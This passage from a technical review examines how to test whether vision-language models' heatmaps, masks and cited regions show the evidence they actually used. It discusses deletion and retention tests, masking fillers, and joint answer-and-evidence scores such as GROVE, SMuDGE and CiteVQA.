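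Training can also improve localisation without clearly making the maps a better guide to what the model uses. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a classifier on brain scans with an extra reward for Grad-CAM maps that flipped or cropped along with the scan. The map's peak then fell on the tumour in 36.0% of cases, up from 27.2%, and the share of the map's weight inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. On three tests of the model's reliance on the marked areas, one score improved (0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57.

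The first two of those tests measure the model's confidence on partly hidden scans, and both numbers rose by 0.05. That could happen if the new model were more confident about incomplete scans, whichever areas were hidden. Hiding areas in random order for each model would have tested this. The changes are also smaller than the variation between different splits of the patients, so they may be noise.

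The same data show why a map can miss the tumour without being faulty. Earlier research had found that the tumour type in these scans can be predicted from areas outside the tumour. Both classifiers were right about pituitary tumours at least 94% of the time, but the maps peaked on the tumour in only 7% and 13% of cases.

### Hiding the region, or hiding everything else

A deletion test checks whether the marked region is necessary for the answer by hiding it and running the model again on the same question. A retention test keeps only the marked region to check whether it is sufficient.

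For a heatmap, both tests have graded versions. In the deletion test, the experimenter hides patches one group at a time, starting with the highest scores, and plots the model's confidence. If the heatmap is good, confidence falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring patches first, so a larger area is better. *Poly-CAM* (2022) attributes both measures to Petsiuk and colleagues.

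Hiding any part of an image may lower a model's accuracy, so a deletion test needs a control. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) provides one for a model that answers questions about images in the V\* Bench dataset. The model was right 83.8% of the time with nothing hidden, 77.7% with random regions hidden, and 36.5% with the same number of regions hidden where its attention was highest. The 41-point difference between the last two figures is good evidence that the model's answers depended on the regions it attended to.

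*Evidence-RL* (2026) builds a similar control into training. It measures how much less likely an answer becomes without the proposed evidence, and compares this with the effect of removing other regions of equal area. For documents, the control regions should also contain a similar amount of text, as in the text-only baseline for localisation scores.

The two tests are more informative together:

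| Hide the marked region | Keep only the marked region | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The model needs the region and can answer from it |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The model needs the region and something outside it |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The region is enough, but so is something else |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | There is no sign that the model used the region |

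For the crude model, a mask over either copy of the figure falls in the third row.

A model that guesses can also give the same answer after the marked region is deleted. It should decline to answer when the evidence is missing, and *DeFacto* (2025) measures how often a model does so. The paper's model abstained 64.1% of the time when the researchers hid the human-annotated evidence, and 61.4% of the time when they replaced the whole image. The paper takes this as confirmation that the model's correct answers depend on visual evidence, but the model failed to abstain in more than a third of cases.

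### Masked images are unfamiliar images

Because masked images look unfamiliar to a model trained on complete ones, its answer may change whether or not the hidden part mattered.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the choice of filler affects a deletion test. It tested seven explanation methods on a model that sorts breast scans into three classes, using four ways of hiding patches. The table shows the area under the confidence curve for Grad-CAM and for patches hidden in random order.

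| How the patches were hidden | Random order | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far darker than any real scan | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White, far brighter than any real scan | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| The darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Excluding the patches from the model's attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With extreme black, Grad-CAM looks hardly better than chance. The random score is also close to one third, the average for a three-class model that ignored the image, so the black patches were probably ruining the prediction wherever they fell. The last method, which removes patches from the model's computations without painting over them, separates Grad-CAM from chance most clearly.

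In the paper's table, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods with all four fillers. The filler mainly affected how far above chance they scored. This is more reassuring than the paper's conclusion that rankings of methods depend strongly on the filler.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls unfamiliar inputs a fundamental weakness of such tests and finds that different measures often rank methods differently. *Poly-CAM* fills the removed regions with a blurred copy of the image to make the inputs less unfamiliar. It still calls visual assessment of the maps the gold standard, but looking at a map can only test whether it is plausible.

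White is a natural filler for documents because a white patch on a white page looks like ordinary paper. But an empty space beside "Total amount" is still odd and might lead a model to look elsewhere for a number.

Editing the evidence avoids much of this, because the page still looks normal. *VisualFLIP* (2026) plans the smallest change to an image that gives the question a different correct answer, and lists everything that must stay the same. On the invoice, the experimenter could change the total to $170,000 and leave the credit limit at $180,000. A model that reads the total would answer "$170,000", while the crude model would still answer "$180,000". The hiding tests couldn't tell these two models apart.

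The direction of the edit matters. If the new total were $190,000, the crude model would copy it because it is the largest sum on the page, and its answer would be the same as that of a model that had read the page correctly.

### CoExVQA's masking experiments

CoExVQA answers only from the contents of its box, so the box passes a kind of retention test by design. It is less obvious whether the relevance heatmap had any effect on the box, and Indrehus and colleagues tested this by changing the heatmap partway through the model's computation.

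The test used two areas, the top 0.70 of the predicted heatmap and the top 0.70 of the relevance prior that the heatmap was trained to match. The heatmap was set to zero either where these areas overlapped or everywhere else. A second version also removed the model's internal features for the same patches. Accuracy without masking was 0.335.

| What they set to zero | In the overlap | Everywhere else |
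|---|---|---|
| Heatmap scores | 0.281 | 0.323 |
| Heatmap scores and patch features | 0.175 | 0.357 |

(The paper's text gives 0.1748 as the size of the drop in the second version, but according to its table this was the accuracy that remained. The drop was 0.160, or 48%.)

Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the model is faithful to its heatmap. The first row shows that the heatmap has some influence, since erasing it in the overlap did more damage than erasing it elsewhere. But the model kept 84% of its accuracy, so it could usually place a useful box without the part of the heatmap that was supposed to matter most.

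The larger drop in the second row is weaker evidence about whether the heatmap is faithful, because the overlap probably covered most of the text on the page. If "top 0.70" means the highest-scoring 70% of patches, the two areas must share at least 40% of the page. The cleaned prior also scores blank paper and page borders near zero. A model that loses its features for most of the text will place worse boxes whether or not its heatmap is faithful.

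They also removed the scores and features of random patches in the overlap. Removing each patch with a probability of 50% lowered accuracy by less than a point, to 0.328, while a probability of 90% lowered it to 0.257. They argue that this pattern, together with the small effect of masking elsewhere, shows that the model depends critically on the region. A simpler explanation would also fit. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, so half of them may be enough to find the answer, while a tenth may be too few.

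Defining the overlap through the prior also means that the experiment can't separate the heatmap from the prior, because the overlap is where the heatmap copied the prior. Deleting the patches where the prior is highest, without using the heatmap, might have had the same effect. Patches that the heatmap marks and the prior doesn't count as "everywhere else", although they are the best evidence of whether the heatmap reveals anything that the prior doesn't.

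The rise to 0.357, about 106 more correct answers out of 4,955, is also harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Indrehus and colleagues say it confirms that the model correctly identifies these patches as uninformative, but removing patches the model was ignoring would have changed nothing. The patches must have been affecting its answers, mostly for the worse, even though the heatmap gave many of them low scores.

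The experiments are reasonable evidence that the heatmap affects the answer a little, but weak evidence that it shows which patches mattered. A better test would choose patches by the heatmap alone, compare them with the same number of other text patches, and record whether the box moved.

### Asking again with most of the page blacked out

EaGERS is a retention test turned into a method for answering questions. Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering*, built it around Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an ordinary vision-language model, with no further training:

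1. The model looks at the page and describes in words where to find the answer.
2. The system divides the page into 25 or 50 cells.
3. Three other models (BLIP, CLIP and ALIGN) score how well each cell matches the description, and a majority vote selects the top 30%.
4. The system fills all the other cells with black.
5. The first model answers the question from what remains, without seeing its earlier description.

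The researchers tested it on DocVQA, with and without a 15% margin around the chosen cells.

| What the model saw | Exact match | ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| The full page | 71.2% | 0.829 |
| 8 of 25 cells | 64.2% | 0.753 |
| 15 of 50 cells | 66.7% | 0.779 |
| 8 of 25 cells with a margin | 72.7% | 0.825 |
| 15 of 50 cells with a margin | 74.5% | 0.833 |

The paper doesn't test random cells, but we can roughly estimate how they would perform. Fifteen random cells out of 50 would contain a short answer about 30% of the time, so exact match would be about 21% at the model's usual accuracy. The actual 66.7% is so much higher that the chosen cells must usually contain the answer.

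The gain from the margin is harder to judge. If the margin adds 15% on every side, it increases the area of an isolated cell by 69%, and up to half of the page could be visible. The extra area might restore words that the grid had cut in two, as the researchers suspect, or it might just make up for poorly chosen cells.

These scores compare the second answer with the correct one. The paper doesn't report how often the second answer matched the first, which the model gave when it could see the full page. The two must sometimes have differed, because exact match rose by more than 3 points in the best version. The visible cells explain the second answer, since the model had no other source on the page. They explain the first only if the model had read the same text when it could see everything. Blacking out most of an invoice also removes competing sums, so the question may be much easier the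 second time.

### When the correct box is not enough

In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) cropped medical images to boxes that were correct by definition, the organ boxes supplied with SLAKE, a dataset of questions about radiology images. They gave four commercial models either the whole image or only the contents of the box, and compared the answers to the 589 anatomy questions to which cropping applied.

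Every model did worse with the crop. On closed questions, which have yes-or-no or single-word answers, accuracy fell by 18.0 points for GPT-5.5 (from 84.8% to 66.8%), 11.5 for Gemini 3 Flash, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.9 for GPT-5.1. Scores on open questions fell by 3.7 to 8.6 points.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to lost context, which is plausible because some of the questions concern size and position. When an organ is enlarged to fill the frame, the image no longer shows how big the organ is or which side of the body it is on. But they acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of lost context from the effect of cropped scans being unfamiliar to the model. They suggest keeping the box fixed while varying how much of its surroundings the model can see, and cropping to a random region of the same size.

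A model can fail a retention test on a region that it needs, because the box marks only the organ that the question is about, which is only part of the evidence. If a mask marked exactly the right organ and the answer changed after cropping the image to it, that would not show that the model had ignored the organ.

Cropping to the annotated boxes had the opposite effect in CoExVQA, where the model only had to read out the text inside. The label that identifies "$180,000" as the total is outside the box, but the annotator already used it to decide where to draw the box. An answer box therefore often contains enough to produce the answer but not enough to justify it. In a medical image, the organ doesn't contain the answer as text, so removing the context leads to wrong answers.

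### Evidence that the model attends to and still gets wrong

A model can attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared models' attention with regions people had marked as evidence. The early layers attended mostly to the question's words, and the later ones concentrated on small parts of the image. On average, the later layers gave the evidence much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. One model attended to the right text but made up a connection between "logitech" and "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training data.

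A mask drawn from this attention would hit the annotation, but it is less certain that it belongs in the "not used" column. High attention is consistent with the model ignoring the evidence and with the model using it but misreading it. The researchers didn't test whether deleting the evidence changed the wrong answers.

They did try making the evidence more visible. They used about 100 annotated examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the evidence, then averaged and smoothed the attention from those layers and dimmed the rest of the image to no less than half its brightness. Exact-match scores rose for all eight models, by 5.7 points on average, across four sets of questions about documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs.

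Because of technical problems, the researchers took the attention for four of the eight models from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, so those four models' gains can't show that they had found the evidence themselves. The two Qwen2.5-VL and two Gemma 3 models used their own attention and gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. Their attention must have contained useful information that they had not fully used in their first answers. But dimming also weakens distractions, so some of the gain may resemble CoExVQA's improvement when patches outside the overlap were removed.

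This kind of highlighting keeps the context that cropping throws away. Chen and colleagues recommend overlays of this sort for medical images.

### Changing the question

CROSS-Bench, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests whether evidence supports the right answer when the question changes. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) describes its 28,000 problems, each with two to five possible answers. In 960 of them, the researchers give the model an extra observation, such as a close-up, and measure how the probability of each answer changes.

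In the paper's main example, a boy in orange holds a blue umbrella and a woman in black holds a red one. There are three conditions:

- **Valid evidence.** The question is about the boy's umbrella and the observation shows it. The probability of "blue" should rise.
- **Broken link.** The question is still about the boy's umbrella, but the observation shows the woman's. It is a correct reading of the wrong umbrella, so it should have no effect.
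- **Changed question.** The question is now about the woman's umbrella. The same observation should raise the probability of "red".

The transfer score measures how well the effect moves to the new answer:

transfer = rise in the new answer's probability / rise in the original answer's probability with valid evidence,

with a maximum of 1. Suppose that valid evidence raises "blue" by 20 percentage points and that, after the question changes, the new evidence raises "red" by 13. The transfer is 0.65. The benchmark averages this over problems in which valid evidence had raised the original answer by more than one percentage point. Leakage is the corresponding score for support that wrongly stays with the original answer.

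The researchers compared several ways of combining the same observations with a model's initial probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained fusion | 84.6% | 0.072 | 0.657 |
| Capacity-matched fusion | 84.3% | 0.512 | 0.286 |
| RIVET | 83.3% | 0.651 | 0.205 |

RIVET, the paper's own method, tracks which object each observation describes and combines the observations separately for each possible answer. Capacity-matched fusion uses the same evidence and training but combines the observations in the same way for every answer. RIVET scores 0.651 on transfer and capacity-matched fusion scores 0.512, which is fairly good evidence that combining the observations separately helps. The two scores cover slightly different sets of problems, but RIVET also scores higher on the problems they share.

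With the most accurate method, almost none of the evidence's benefit transferred when the question changed, and most of it stayed with the old answer. This method would have ranked first in a test that measured only whether the evidence improved accuracy.

The broken-link results are less informative for RIVET and capacity-matched fusion. Their probabilities didn't change, most likely because a fixed check had discarded the mismatched evidence. A separate test held the new question fixed and supplied evidence about either the right object or the wrong one. RIVET raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.229 with the right evidence and 0.022 with the wrong evidence. Capacity-matched fusion raised it by 0.225 and 0.063, respectively.

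The same idea would extend the earlier check that leaves only the tax visible on the invoice and asks for the total. The experimenter could also ask for the tax, which the model should then give. CROSS-Bench needs a fixed list of possible answers. Document questions don't normally have one, but the amounts printed on the invoice could serve as the list.

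## Scoring the answer and its evidence together

Most benchmarks compare a model's answers and regions with annotations, without changing the image and running the model again. They report a separate average for each, which can hide how often a correct answer comes with the correct region. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and marks the correct region for 60. The averages would be the same whether it did both on the same 60 questions or on only 20, with 40 correct answers paired with wrong regions and 40 wrong answers paired with correct regions.

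A joint score avoids this by combining the answer and the region for each question before averaging.

### How GROVE works

Nasr Azadani and colleagues published one such score, GROVE (grounded evidence evaluation), in May 2026 with their image benchmark, VISTAQA. Each question gets two scores:

- The answer score A is 1 if a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judges the answer correct, and 0 otherwise.
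- The mask score M pairs predicted masks with annotated ones so that their total IoU is as high as possible, then divides that total by the number of predicted or annotated masks, whichever is larger. Missing and surplus masks therefore both lower it.

The two are then combined as a geometric mean, with a floor of 0.1 under each:

GROVE = √(max(A, 0.1) × max(M, 0.1)).

| Case | A | M | Calculation | GROVE |
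|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | 0.8 | √(1 × 0.8) | 0.89 |
| Answer only | 1 | 0 | √(1 × 0.1) | 0.32 |
| Region only | 0 | 0.8 | √(0.1 × 0.8) | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | √(0.1 × 0.1) | 0.10 |

Both kinds of partial success occur in the benchmark. Several systems correctly answered that some stained-glass windows were circular but masked irrelevant parts of the image. Several others masked a blue vehicle accurately but answered that it was to the right of a truck, when it was ahead of the truck.

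The mask score depends heavily on how the evidence is divided into masks. Suppose the annotation for the invented invoice has two masks of equal size, one on the label "Total amount" and one on the value, and the model answers correctly. If it predicts a single mask that matches the value exactly, M is 0.5 and GROVE is 0.71. If it instead predicts a single mask over the whole total row, the IoU with either annotated mask is 0.083, so M is 0.04, which the floor raises to 0.1. GROVE is then 0.32, the same as with no mask, although a clerk could confirm the answer from that row.

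The judge adds a little noise to the scores. Its verdicts on 250 answers agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it makes odd mistakes. When asked how many people were carrying a red shopping bag, one system answered that there was no red shopping bag in the image. The judge marked this wrong, although the reference answer was 0.

### Questions about absent objects

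For the 314 questions about absent objects, a response that points out the absence and draws no mask scores 1. M is 0 if the response draws any mask and 1 if it draws none, even if the answer describes the missing object in detail.

These questions make up 27% of the benchmark, so they strongly affect every average. A system that never drew a mask would have an average mask score of 27.1 out of 100. If it also answered every question correctly, its GROVE would be 50.2, higher than any system's score in the original paper. If it instead denied the premise of every question, it would score 34.4, higher than all nine tested systems that don't use SAM3, the separate segmentation model.

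The floor is partly responsible. With a floor of 0.01, the system with perfect answers and no masks would drop to 34.4, just below the best published system. Nasr Azadani and colleagues show that varying the floor between 0.01 and 0.1 doesn't change the order of their 14 systems. It would, however, change the order of a list that included extreme strategies like these.

### Results from May to November 2026

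The five best systems in the original paper each combine a general vision-language model with SAM3.

| Model combined with SAM3 | Answers correct | Mean mask score | GROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Thinking | 61.02% | 41.98 | 45.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.15% | 39.91 | 43.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.65% | 36.02 | 42.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.50% | 39.26 | 41.50 |
| Gemini 3 | 62.32% | 34.99 | 39.63 |

Gemini 3 has the most correct answers of the five but the lowest joint score. The other nine systems, most of them built to produce masks themselves, scored between 11.78 and 29.02.

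In November, *Grounding the Ungroundable* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reported a newer result of 54.65, using open models and no additional training. Qwen3.6-27B answers the question and draws boxes around its evidence, and SAM3 turns the boxes into masks. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks only whether the question assumes something that isn't in the image, without seeing the answer.

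About four-fifths of the new system's 9-point lead over GPT-5.4-Thinking comes from questions about absent objects, where it scored 75.2 and GPT-5.4-Thinking scored 47.9. When the object was present, the new system answered 56.6% of questions correctly, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5.4-Thinking. The premise check also wrongly overrode 110 answers about objects that were present, 63 of which had been correct. So the higher joint score doesn't mean the new system is generally better at answering questions.

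Later versions, some using a Qwen model released in August 2026, did no better. None of these scores is for the strongest proprietary models available at the end of the year.

### Whether right answers and good masks fall on different questions

Nasr Azadani and colleagues infer from the gap between the separate averages and GROVE that correct answers and accurate masks "often occur on different samples". The gap alone can't establish this, because GROVE uses a floor and a square root and so isn't on the same scale as the averages. GROVE is also higher than the mean mask score in all five combined systems.

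A fairer test is whether right answers and good masks occur together less often than they would by chance. The paper doesn't report the counts this requires, but we can recover much of the information from its averages.

For absent objects, A and M can each be only 0 or 1. If T is the share of right answers, E the share of empty masks and x the share of questions with both, then

GROVE = 0.1 + 0.216 × (T + E) + 0.468 × x.

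The paper reports everything except x. Solving for x gives a nearly whole number of questions for each of the five systems, which is a good sign that the reconstruction is right.

When the object is present, the mask score can take any value, so the same method doesn't work. However, the paper reports the average product of the two scores after the floor is applied. If answers and masks were unrelated, that average would equal the product of the two scores' separate averages. The paper doesn't report the average mask score after the floor, but it can't exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × the ordinary average, which gives an upper limit on the product expected by chance.

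| Model combined with SAM3 | Object absent: both right, of 314 | Expected by chance | Object present: average product | Most expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Thinking | 100 | 83 | 0.290 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 157 | 124 | 0.224 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 141 | 108 | 0.223 | 0.217 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 44 | 0.281 | 0.269 |
| Gemini 3 | 117 | 118 | 0.168 | 0.164 |

Right answers and good masks occur together more often than chance predicts in every comparison except Gemini 3's on absent objects, where the rate is about what chance predicts. The low joint scores therefore come mainly from poor masks, and there is no sign that good masks are less common when the answer is right.

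Gemini 3's results show how an overall average can be misleading. Its mask score was 92.0 and its accuracy 41% when the object was absent, compared with 13.8 and 70% when it was present. Most of its mask score comes from drawing nothing when the object was absent, even though it usually got those questions wrong.

Ishraq and colleagues give a direct count for their own system on the 843 questions about objects that were present. They call a mask good if M is at least 0.5.

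| | Good mask | Weak mask |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 26.3% | 30.2% |
| Wrong answer | 8.8% | 34.6% |

If answer correctness and mask quality were unrelated, about 20% of the questions would fall in the first cell. The mask was good for 47% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers.

The 30.2%, about 255 questions, probably overstates how often the system gives a right answer with wrong evidence. In 161 cases, the system answered correctly but drew several masks where the annotation has one, which limits M to 0.5 even if one of the masks fits perfectly. Where the extra masks had a counterpart to match, the fit was about as good as elsewhere.

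A better cross-tabulation would report these four cells for every system, report cases with absent objects separately, and distinguish masks that missed the evidence from masks that marked it along with other regions. It would also split the questions by difficulty. Small or blurry images make both answering and masking harder, so right answers and good masks would tend to coincide even if the mask had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

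### Joint scores for documents

In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues proposed a score called SMuDGE to make groundedness count in document question answering. It is a weighted sum:

score = 0.25 × text match + 0.75 × grounding.

The text match requires numbers to be exactly right, apart from their scale or format. The grounding score is e^(−d/(1−d)), where d is the distance on the page between the correct answer and the model's answer, measured as a fraction of the page's dimensions. If the model's answer isn't on the page, the grounding score is zero. The weights can be changed, but the researchers chose 0.25 because, on one dataset, it favoured models whose confidence matched their accuracy.

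SMuDGE locates an answer by searching for it in the page's OCR text, without the model marking a region, so it assigns any answer identical to the correct one to the correct location. On the invoice, the crude model that copied "$180,000" from the credit-limit line would get a perfect score. SMuDGE can therefore distinguish wrong answers that appear on the page from invented ones, but it can't detect when a model takes the right answer from the wrong place.

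A weighted sum also lets a high score on one part offset a low score on the other. If the correct answer is "up to 12 milligrams", the response "up to 1z milligrams" scores 0.75 because it is in the right place, even though the number is unreadable. It is unclear how much credit nearby wrong answers get. In one published example, a wrong figure a fifth of the page away has a grounding score of 0.02, but the formula gives 0.78.

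Scoring with SMuDGE changed the position of every entry in the top ten of the DocVQA leaderboard except human performance and the model Qwen2-VL. In 180 cases where SMuDGE and the usual text score ranked two answers differently, three researchers preferred the answer SMuDGE scored higher more often than not on all three datasets.

CiteVQA, by Ma and colleagues, requires the model to cite regions itself. Its 1,897 questions cover 711 PDFs that average 41 pages. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) counts a response only if a judge model rates the answer at least 4 out of 5 and the evidence also passes. The evidence passes if the cited boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements at an IoU of 0.5, or if the judge rates their relevance at least 4 out of 5.

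| Model | Mean answer rating (out of 100) | Crucial elements found | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 11.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus have similar answer ratings, but their SAA differs by more than 40 points. The judge's relevance rating strongly affects these scores. GPT-5.4's average recall is 31%, so it can have passed the box test on at most 52% of the questions, and at least 7 points of its SAA must come from the relevance rating alone.

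Ma and colleagues call a right answer with the wrong citation an "attribution hallucination". They found that imprecise box edges explained only 1% to 5% of all failures, while wrong pages and wrong elements explained 35% to 52%. Image resolution also matters. Halving the number of pixels per page cut Qwen3-VL-235B's SAA from 22.5% to 11.8%, but its answer rating fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Many of the open models received smaller page images than GPT-5.4 did, which may explain some of their deficit.

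DocAttriBench, by De Grandis and colleagues, uses a simpler rule, under which an answer passes only if its text accuracy and box F1 both exceed 0.5. On the benchmark's DocVQA questions, Qwen3-VL-32B without fine-tuning had a text accuracy of 72.9% and a box F1 of 41.8. Its joint score, the share of questions on which it passed both tests, was 29.3%. The joint score also helps to judge trade-offs. After fine-tuning, their 8-billion-parameter model located answers much better but answered slightly less accurately, and its joint score rose from 10.8% to 44.1%.

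Multiplying the separate scores gives a rough estimate of the joint score if the two were unrelated, about 30% for the 32B model and 47% for the fine-tuned one. The actual joint scores are slightly lower, so there is no sign of the positive link found in VISTAQA. *PageRecall* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about scientific papers. An auditor checked each answer against the pages it cited, and support from those pages was "close to independent" of whether the answer was right.

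Withdrawing all of that system's unsupported answers cut its multiple-choice accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7%, because many of them had been right and a blank scored the same as a mistake. A strict joint score would give unsupported answers no credit, but it would still not reward leaving a question blank.

### Masks drawn by a second model

In the combined systems on VISTAQA, the answering model writes a text prompt and SAM3 draws the mask. A good mask shows that SAM3 could find the evidence from that prompt, but not that the answering model used it. On the invoice, the crude model could copy "$180,000" from the credit-limit line and send SAM3 the prompt "total amount". If SAM3 marked the total accurately, the system would get a high GROVE for an answer that came from a different line.

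A bad mask is just as hard to interpret. SAM3 had often missed the right object during the benchmark's construction, so Gemini 3's low mask scores may reflect its prompts or SAM3's errors as much as what Gemini 3 saw.

In Ishraq and colleagues' system, the answering model chooses the location by drawing a box, and SAM3 only traces the outline. Replacing SAM3 with an older version made almost no difference on their development questions (71.74 compared with 71.72). The mask is therefore a better indication of where the answering model locates the evidence. But the model writes its answer before drawing the boxes, so the boxes could still be a justification added afterwards.

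The same division of work can greatly improve scores on document questions. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested six open models on 719 CiteVQA questions. The models found at most 8.1% of the crucial elements when they had to write box coordinates, but 25.9–46.9% when they quoted their evidence and a separate retrieval model matched each quote to a region of the document. The share of right answers without adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%.

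Many of these models could quote the right passage but couldn't write its coordinates. This weakens Ma and colleagues' interpretation of a wrong box as a sign that the answer was grounded in the wrong passage.

But some of this result comes from the retrieval model itself. Given only the question and the answering model's number of regions to return, it found 22.7% to 29.1% of the crucial elements. For Qwen3.5-9B, it found 22.7% this way, compared with 25.2% when it used the answering model's quotes. For three of the six answering models, using the question and the model's answer worked better than using the quotes. A region found this way matches the question and answer, but the answering model may not have read it.

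The retrieval step also returns a region for every quote, even if the model invented the quote. If a model made up a line such as "Total due: $180,000", the system would probably return the row with the real total. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rejecting quotes that match their region poorly, although an invented quote this close to the printed text might still pass.
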